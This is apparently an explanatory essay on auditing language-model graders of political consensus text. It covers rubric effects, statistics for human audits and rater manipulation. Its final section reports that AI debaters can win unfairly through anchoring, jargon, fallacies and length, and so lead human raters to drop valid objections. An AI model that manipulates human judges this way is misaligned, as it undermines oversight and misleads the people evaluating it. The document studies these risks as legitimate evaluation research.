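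The drop in kappa from 0.76 to 0.55 suggests that the two Claude models share something that GPT-5 lacks. Part of the drop may come from the method, because Anthropic used answer probabilities for the Claude graders but had only GPT-5's final choices. The graders also applied the rubric differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was neutral but avoided the request, or in which one side got a much better argument, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4.

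### Consistency and accuracy

Anthropic acknowledges that the verdicts are unbalanced and considers agreement between humans a better benchmark than raw percentages or kappa. By that measure, models from different companies agree with each other more than people do, but they could still be making the same mistakes. If two graders both mistake the longer response for the more helpful one, they will agree whenever the lengths differ.

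Some of the human disagreement may also be informative. A Democrat and a Republican can read the same two arguments and honestly differ about which is stronger. A bridging score is supposed to measure this kind of difference, so a grader that removes it becomes less useful even though it is more consistent. Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the disagreement among its human graders came from politics and how much from carelessness.

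Anthropic had good reason to automate the test, because comparing thousands of responses by hand would have taken too much work. It published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also cautions that other graders might give different scores and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Andy Hall, a political scientist who studies how Americans perceive bias in AI models, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that AI companies shouldn't grade themselves on ideological bias. His reasons include that a model may be unable to detect bias from its own training, and that models' ratings of slant often differ from the American public's. He adds that the public wouldn't trust even an accurate self-assessment.

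Using GPT-5 as a second grader partly addresses the first and last of these points, because a competitor's model has no special tie to Claude, but it doesn't address the second. Hall holds that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so the best available standard is how people perceive the text. If that is right, only a comparison with people can establish accuracy, even when Claude and GPT-5 agree.

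Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again measures even-handedness with the 1,350 pairs. Anthropic is more cautious about simulated people elsewhere in the document, where it calls a test of political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar test with five types of bias, including one-sided coverage that omits legitimate viewpoints. According to Hall, OpenAI also uses its own model as the judge.

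### What a shared rubric does to a panel

All three of Anthropic's graders used the same instructions, which Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so replacing the grader with GPT-5 still meant grading by the company's idea of even-handedness. A good rubric can make raters more accurate by clarifying the question, but it can also make their ratings more alike without improving accuracy.

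Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, measured the effect of a rubric on a panel that placed Middle Eastern and North African political parties on scales from −10 to +10. The raters first saw only the names of the two ends of each scale and later received written definitions. Across eight raters from seven laboratories, the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 2.43 points to 2.12. Gara could compare individual scores before and after for two of the models, Gemini and Grok. Most changed little, but 19% moved by at least three points.

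Some of these changes look like corrections. Without a definition, one model gave Likud, an Israeli party, +4 for commitment to liberal democracy because it holds elections. The model gave −3 when the definition said that how a party uses power also counts. Gara argues that a rubric that pushed the raters in an arbitrary direction would not have brought them closer together. That argument seems too strong, because a precise but mistaken definition can also produce agreement. Gara accepts that the experiment can't show whether the raters converged on the truth or on whatever the rubric led them to, and people have not yet scored the same parties.

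The early-voting note shows how the two can differ. Suppose people on both sides would rate it 0.3 because its figure is out of date.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rubric that rewards a neutral tone and an official source | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

With the rubric, the graders agree much more closely with each other, but their scores are much further from people's opinions. An operator who saw only the graders' scores would conclude the rubric had worked.

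Definitions can also hide a real ambiguity. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government and now rules the country. On a scale from opposing to supporting the regime, five of Gara's nine models placed it at −9 or −10, and four between +7 and +8. The ratings reflected the same facts but different interpretations of "the regime", as either the old government or the new one. A stricter definition could have removed this disagreement only by choosing one interpretation. A rubric for notes similarly hides disagreement among readers if it decides in advance whether a joke needs a correction.

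### Different models or different evidence

Changing a grader's source of information may matter more than changing its developer. In a small pilot, Gara had one model score parties from cited documents instead of from memory. Across the 117 scores available for comparison, the new scores differed from the model's earlier ones by 3.7 points on average. The nine models, all working from memory, differed from one another by only about two points. American and Chinese models agreed with each other nearly as closely as with models from their own country. The pilot doesn't show whether the new scores were better, but it shows that the close agreement among models from eight laboratories depended heavily on all of them answering from memory.

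Each kind of change removes a different dependence.

| Change to the grader | What it can remove | What the grader may still share with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| A new persona or prompt | Some differences in emphasis | Knowledge, tastes and favouritism |
| Another model family | Favouritism and mistakes peculiar to the writer's family | Mistakes common to most models; a taste for model-written text |
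| Another rubric | Criteria that the writer had instructions to meet | Ignorance of the facts |
| Documents found separately from the writer's | Gaps and outdated facts in the models' memory | A poor sense of what readers care about |
| Training on real rating histories | Reliance on a model's own idea of what people like | Ignorance of facts that past ratings don't contain |

Even a grader built by another company needs documents from a separate search. If it reads only the link in the early-voting note, it will find the bill as introduced and confirm the wrong figure.

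Rating histories are another kind of evidence. A predictor trained on them, like the one behind Supernotes, learns which notes people find helpful from their ratings, not from a language model's impression of a Democrat or a Republican. Human judgments can also come from a small group. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes judges that learn from a bipartisan team of experts. That would give the judges expertise that most raters lack, though experts from both parties may agree about things that divide ordinary voters. Forum AI sells this approach as an independent check, so it has an interest in the claim.

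In the hospital case, a grader from another family would probably miss the board's decision too. A grader trained on past ratings might have learned that people object when a note leaves out a longer journey to an emergency department, but it would need the newspaper article to detect that this merger involved a longer journey. Providing both the article and the rating history would probably help more than adding eight model families that had neither.

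## How should people audit consensus that models have approved?

The most direct way to check a grader is to have people rate a random sample of the texts it graded. This is a held-out human audit if nobody uses the ratings to train, prompt or select the writer or the grader. The audit can estimate how often the grader's approval matches people's and show which side objects when they differ.

### The steps of an audit

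Suppose a writer drafts 10,000 notes in a month, and a simulated jury from the same model family passes 7,200 of them. The operator could audit the process like this:

1. Define approval before anyone rates anything. Here, people approve a note if more than half of the raters on each side call it helpful. An operator who chose the definition afterwards could pick the most flattering one.
2. Draw 400 of the 10,000 notes at random, so that nobody can select showpieces. In the human test of Supernotes, participants saw only posts on which the simulated jury already preferred the Supernote.
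3. Leave the notes that the jury rejected in the draw. Otherwise the audit can find bad notes that the jury passed, but not good ones that it threw out.
4. Recruit equal numbers of raters from each side and assign notes to them at random. When people choose what to rate, a note may attract mainly its supporters or its opponents.
5. Hide who wrote each note and what score the jury gave it. Raters might otherwise judge the idea of AI fact-checking, or copy the jury's verdict. If readers will later see an "AI-generated" label, a second group can rate the same notes with the label to measure its effect.
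6. Report each side separately. If 60% of all ratings are favourable, both sides may be at 60%, or one may be at 85% and the other at 35%.
7. Calculate bridging scores from the human ratings and compare them with the jury's scores for the same notes. This shows how much the jury inflates the scores.

Suppose the 400 notes come out as follows.

| | People approve | People don't approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
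| Jury passes | 222 | 58 | 280 |
| Jury rejects | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

People turned down 58 of the 280 notes the jury passed, or 21%. They also approved 15% of the notes the jury rejected, which suggests that about 420 good notes were among the 2,800 it rejected that month. This estimate can't be made for X because nobody there rates the discarded drafts. If a jury rejects nearly everything, a random sample will contain few passed notes, so the operator can draw 200 passed notes and 200 rejected ones, then weight the results by the total number of notes in each category.

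The number of raters per note also affects the result. Suppose 60% of the people on each side would call a note helpful. With ten raters per side, the chance of a majority (at least six) rating it helpful is 63% on each side, so the note gets a majority on both sides 40% of the time. With 50 raters per side, this rises to about 81%. A simulated jury of 1,000 would almost always approve the note, so it could seem too generous compared with a human panel of ten even if it predicted every individual's rating perfectly. The two panels should therefore be the same size.

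*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting scores that models assign, which includes reporting how reliable the human ratings are. An operator could measure that reliability by having new people rate 50 of the notes again and counting how many verdicts change. The standard also treats a grader's ordering and its scale separately, because a jury that overrates every note equally still ranks them correctly. The signed average error and the share of notes that cross the threshold would both reveal the inflation.

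The standard also calls for comparing the jury with a simple baseline, such as a predictor that uses only the words in a note. If the baseline matches people's ratings as well as the jury does, the jury may have learned little more than which kinds of notes people usually like.

### How precise the result is

People approved 240 of the 400 notes, or 60%. For a share p of n randomly drawn texts, the 95% margin of error is

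1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate for the month is probably between 55% and 65%. Halving the margin would take four times as many notes. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, since 400 notes would give almost the same margin for a million drafts as for 10,000.

The calculation requires each of the 400 ratings to be of a different note. Suppose instead that ten people each rate the same 40 notes, and the operator calculates the share of favourable ratings. Ratings of the same note tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.3, then under the formula for correlated graders, ten ratings of one note count as 2.7 independent ratings. The 400 ratings then count as about 108, and the margin grows to 9 points.

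Rare faults are harder to measure. If none of the 400 notes contains a certain fault, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, which would be 75 notes a month.

### Combining human ratings with the grader's scores

The jury has scored the other 9,600 notes as well, and an operator can use these scores without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few human measurements with many predictions:

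estimate = average grader score on the unaudited texts + average of (human score − grader score) on the audited texts

Suppose the jury passed 72% of the unaudited notes. In the audit it passed 70% and people approved 60%, so the human-minus-grader gap is −10 points and the estimate is 62%. This is higher than the 60% from people alone because the random draw happened to include slightly fewer of the notes that the jury liked. The 95% margin is

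1.96 √( s²_gap / n + s²_grader / N )

where s²_gap is the variance of the gap on the n audited texts, and s²_grader is the variance of the grader's scores on the N unaudited ones. With thousands of unaudited texts, almost all the uncertainty comes from the gap.

If the grader predicts people's ratings badly, this margin can be wider than the one from human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the grader a weight λ:

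estimate = human average + λ × (grader average on unaudited texts − grader average on audited texts)

The estimate ignores the grader when λ = 0 and is the same as before when λ = 1. The method chooses the weight λ that makes the margin smallest. In this example, λ is about 0.62.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. It needs two figures from the audit. The jury's sensitivity is the share of approved notes that it passes, here 222 of 240, or 92.5%. Its specificity is the share of unapproved notes that it rejects, here 102 of 160, or 64%. The corrected rate is

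(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| Method | Estimated approval | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdicts alone | 72% | 0.9 points |
| Human ratings alone | 60% | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 4.3 points |
| *PPI++* | 61% | 3.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 64% | 6.3 points |

The jury's own figure has the smallest margin of error but is the most misleading, because the margin covers only sampling error and not the jury's bias.

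Error-rate correction does worst here, but it stays unbiased when the audited texts contain a different share of good text from the rest, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. An operator who draws the audit at random from the same month's notes doesn't need this protection. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference give a more precise estimate than error-rate correction.

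Error-rate correction also needs an accurate grader. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least 85% on both before the method can beat using the same human ratings directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

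### How many human ratings a grader can save

The number of human ratings that the grader's scores can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's scores and people's. Even with unlimited grader scores, n human-rated texts give an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) human-rated texts would give alone.

| Correlation ρ | Most that 400 human-rated texts can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 440 |
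| 0.45 | 502 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

In the example, ρ is 0.6 and 9,600 notes are unaudited, so the 400 audited notes are as informative as about 613 would be without the jury's scores. The scores help, but the operator still needs people to rate hundreds of notes.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a stricter limit. If a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The model's accuracy here is the share of its texts that people approve, and the grader's is the share of its verdicts that match people's. Suppose people approve 90 of the model's 100 notes, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 15. The grader then makes more mistakes than there are bad notes, so its verdicts give little information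 about how many notes are bad.

The limit doesn't apply to the jury in the example, which agrees with people on 81% of notes while people approve only 60%. But it could apply to the same jury if the writer improved. As writers improve, graders have to improve too, or their scores will save fewer human ratings.

Raw agreement with people is a poor guide to these savings because, as in Anthropic's test, even random verdicts usually match when most verdicts are favourable. Dorner and colleagues also tested real graders. When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below half. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

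The proof assumes that the auditor samples texts uniformly at random, and cleverer sampling can do somewhat better. Larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than writing, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. The millions of past ratings on Community Notes might be enough to train one for notes, but only an audit on new model-written notes could confirm that.

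### Why one writer's audit may not fit another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a grader's error rates once and using them to correct the scores of every later writer can go badly wrong. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

Fiedler had two graders, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma 4's J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large showed a similar difference, so Gemma 4 being from the same model family as Gemma 3 is unlikely to be the main cause. In the harder of the two subjects Fiedler tested, applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

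The same mistake could easily happen with notes. Suppose the jury's sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 64% come from an audit of human-written notes, but its specificity is only 30% on notes from its own model family because it misses the same flaws as the writer. If people would approve 60% of these notes, the jury passes 83.5% of them, and a correction based on the human-written notes changes this to 84%. The corrected figure is no better than the raw one, but it looks more trustworthy. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before using the same correction for them.

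### Why an audit wears out

Audit data is no longer held out once the audit's results influence the system. The guarantee in *Prediction-Powered Inference* requires a grader that is independent of the audited data, so it doesn't cover a jury that the operator has tuned on those 400 notes.

Suppose the operator tries 20 new prompts for the jury and keeps the one that agrees best with the 400 human verdicts. If every prompt's true rate of agreement with people is 80%, and their chance errors are independent, the best one will score nearly 84% on average. On new notes, it will still agree with people only 80% of the time. Training on the verdicts can inflate the score even more, since a model can memorise them.

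Ratings from Community Notes users on X can't serve as a held-out audit because they also guide the writers, for example through the Recent Context Rejector that Miller and colleagues describe. In the Collaborative Notes that De and colleagues studied, someone who asked for a change is hardly a neutral judge of the revised note. These are good uses of human feedback, but measuring the result would require separate ratings.

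The surest remedy is to draw a fresh sample. The operator can use last month's audit to improve the jury, then have people rate 400 new notes to find out whether it worked. To find out only whether the new jury is better than the old one, people need to rate just the notes on which the two give different verdicts, because the others add zero to the difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes an audit that works this way and uses a model to suggest which disagreements people should rate. Every disagreement must keep a minimum chance of selection, and the operator must choose the notes before anyone knows the human verdicts. A biased model can then waste ratings on the wrong notes, but it can't make the result invalid.

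Limiting the number of queries also slows the wear. An outside auditor can keep the ratings private and answer only yes or no to questions such as "Does this version agree with people at least 80% of the time?" After k answers, the operator's choice of jury can depend on them in at most 2^k ways. A standard worst-case bound then gives a 95% margin of

√( ln(40 × 2^k) / 2n )

For 400 notes, the margin is 6.8 points before any answers, 9.5 after five and 14.8 after twenty. These margins are wider than the earlier ones because they hold whatever strategy the operator uses. Giving exact percentages would use up the audit faster, since each one reveals more than a yes or no.

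Raters need rotating as well. A fixed panel gets used to the writing model's style, and if the panel's verdicts influence the model, its notes may come to fit that panel's tastes instead of the public's. But new raters may be stricter than the old ones. If they also rate 50 notes from the previous audit, the operator can tell whether a change in ratings comes from the raters or from the notes.

### A survey with 10,000 raters

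Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall's survey of perceived political slant is an example of large-scale human rating. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and Americans compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

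On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Reporting the parties separately matters because Republican raters alone could have made a combined average lean left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, and the change was largest among Republicans.

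The results also go out of date quickly. In the first survey, people perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a new round in late summer 2025. In that round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people perceived as unslanted.

The survey is not an audit of consensus text. The researchers chose most of the questions, many of which depend on values, and an answer can seem unslanted even if neither side approves of it. Hall also acknowledges that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased.

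Harrison also reports that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, whereas Anthropic can repeat its even-handedness test on every new model because models do the grading. Hall suggests that companies could occasionally survey small groups and train models on their responses, though he said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately. A model trained this way would be another simulated rater and would need its own audit.

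### Objections to relying on human raters

Disagreement among people makes it unclear what right answer an audit should compare the grader with. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people agree or that some rule settles their disputes. A bridging audit is supposed to measure disagreement between the sides, so it can't assume agreement. It needs a rule, such as a majority on each side, and a different rule would give a different approval rate. Publishing the individual ratings would let others apply their own rule.

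A more serious objection is that people may approve of false text, a danger that Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking", so the audit needs a separate accuracy check. The checkers should look for their own sources and not know how people rated the notes. If, for example, they find false claims in 12 of the 240 notes that people approved, the error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The operator should report this next to the approval rate, because a rise in approval could hide a rise in errors if the two were combined into a single score.

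The checkers should also examine the notes that people did not approve, since some will be accurate but about divisive subjects. Omissions are harder to find. For the note about the hospital merger, a checker who read only official documents would miss the board's plan to move the emergency department, so at least some of the checkers need local or specialist knowledge.

Raters may also use AI to rate the notes, in which case part of the audit would again be models grading models. Suppose people would give the hospital note 0.5 and the jury gives it 0.9. If one in five raters asks the jury's model and copies its answer, the average rises to 0.58. The measured error then falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and the jury looks more accurate than it is. An operator can plant notes with faults that the jury has missed before and look for raters who miss the same faults, although some honest raters will miss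 them too. A stronger check would be to have a small group rate the notes under supervision.

Finally, organised groups can manipulate ratings. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. Some simulated raters behaved normally, except that they marked down helpful notes from one political side.

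When these bad raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. Fewer bad raters could suppress notes when honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side. In the most vulnerable condition, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

The algorithm filters out raters whose verdicts often differ from the final result. The filter failed against larger groups of bad raters because they changed the result itself. In a version where bad raters marked down all helpful notes regardless of side, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters.

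The simulation gives bad raters an unrealistic advantage, since they always know which notes are truly helpful enough to publish. It also reduces politics to a single dimension, as the algorithm does. Still, it is a good reason not to treat ratings on an open platform as a neutral audit. People organising to sway an audit would find it harder if raters were recruited and assigned items at random, because they would have to get onto the panel and couldn't choose what they rated.

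An audit can also collect much more complete ratings than a platform does. Even with only honest, unpolarised raters, the simulated algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The two simulations differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests missing ratings cause many of the errors.

### Can debate between models help raters?

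Raters may judge notes better if one model attacks a note and another defends it, as Li and colleagues propose. In the hospital case, the attacking model might search local news and find the board's decision. The rater would then only have to check the article, which is much easier than finding it.

Some evidence suggests that debate helps people judge facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI systems argued opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 before human judges. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptical judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds that people benefit, and its title gives a reason not to replace human judges with a weaker model.

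In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. That accuracy could make them useful for checking facts, but a simulated rater has to predict how the person it represents would rate a statement. It will do that badly if it rejects false claims that the person would believe.

Debate can also mislead people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines four ways a debater might win unfairly: anchoring the judge on an early claim, using jargon, using fallacies and arguing at length. Its human experiment, planned for 400 participants who each judge one debate, tests whether these tactics shift verdicts. If they do, a skilled defender could persuade raters to drop a valid objection. Two debaters from the writer's model family could also both overlook the board's decision, and the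 rater might then assume that nothing was missing.

Debate therefore seems better suited to the accuracy check than to the approval ratings. Ordinary readers won't see a debate before they read a note, so ratings from people who have seen one don't measure how readers will respond. An operator who wants debate in both parts could show it to a random half of the raters and report the two halves separately. Operators should still split the results by political side, because the uneven gains in the COVID-19 experiment suggest that debate might change one side's ratings more than the other's. In that case, debate could raise accuracy and still make the two sides' ratings of a note differ more.
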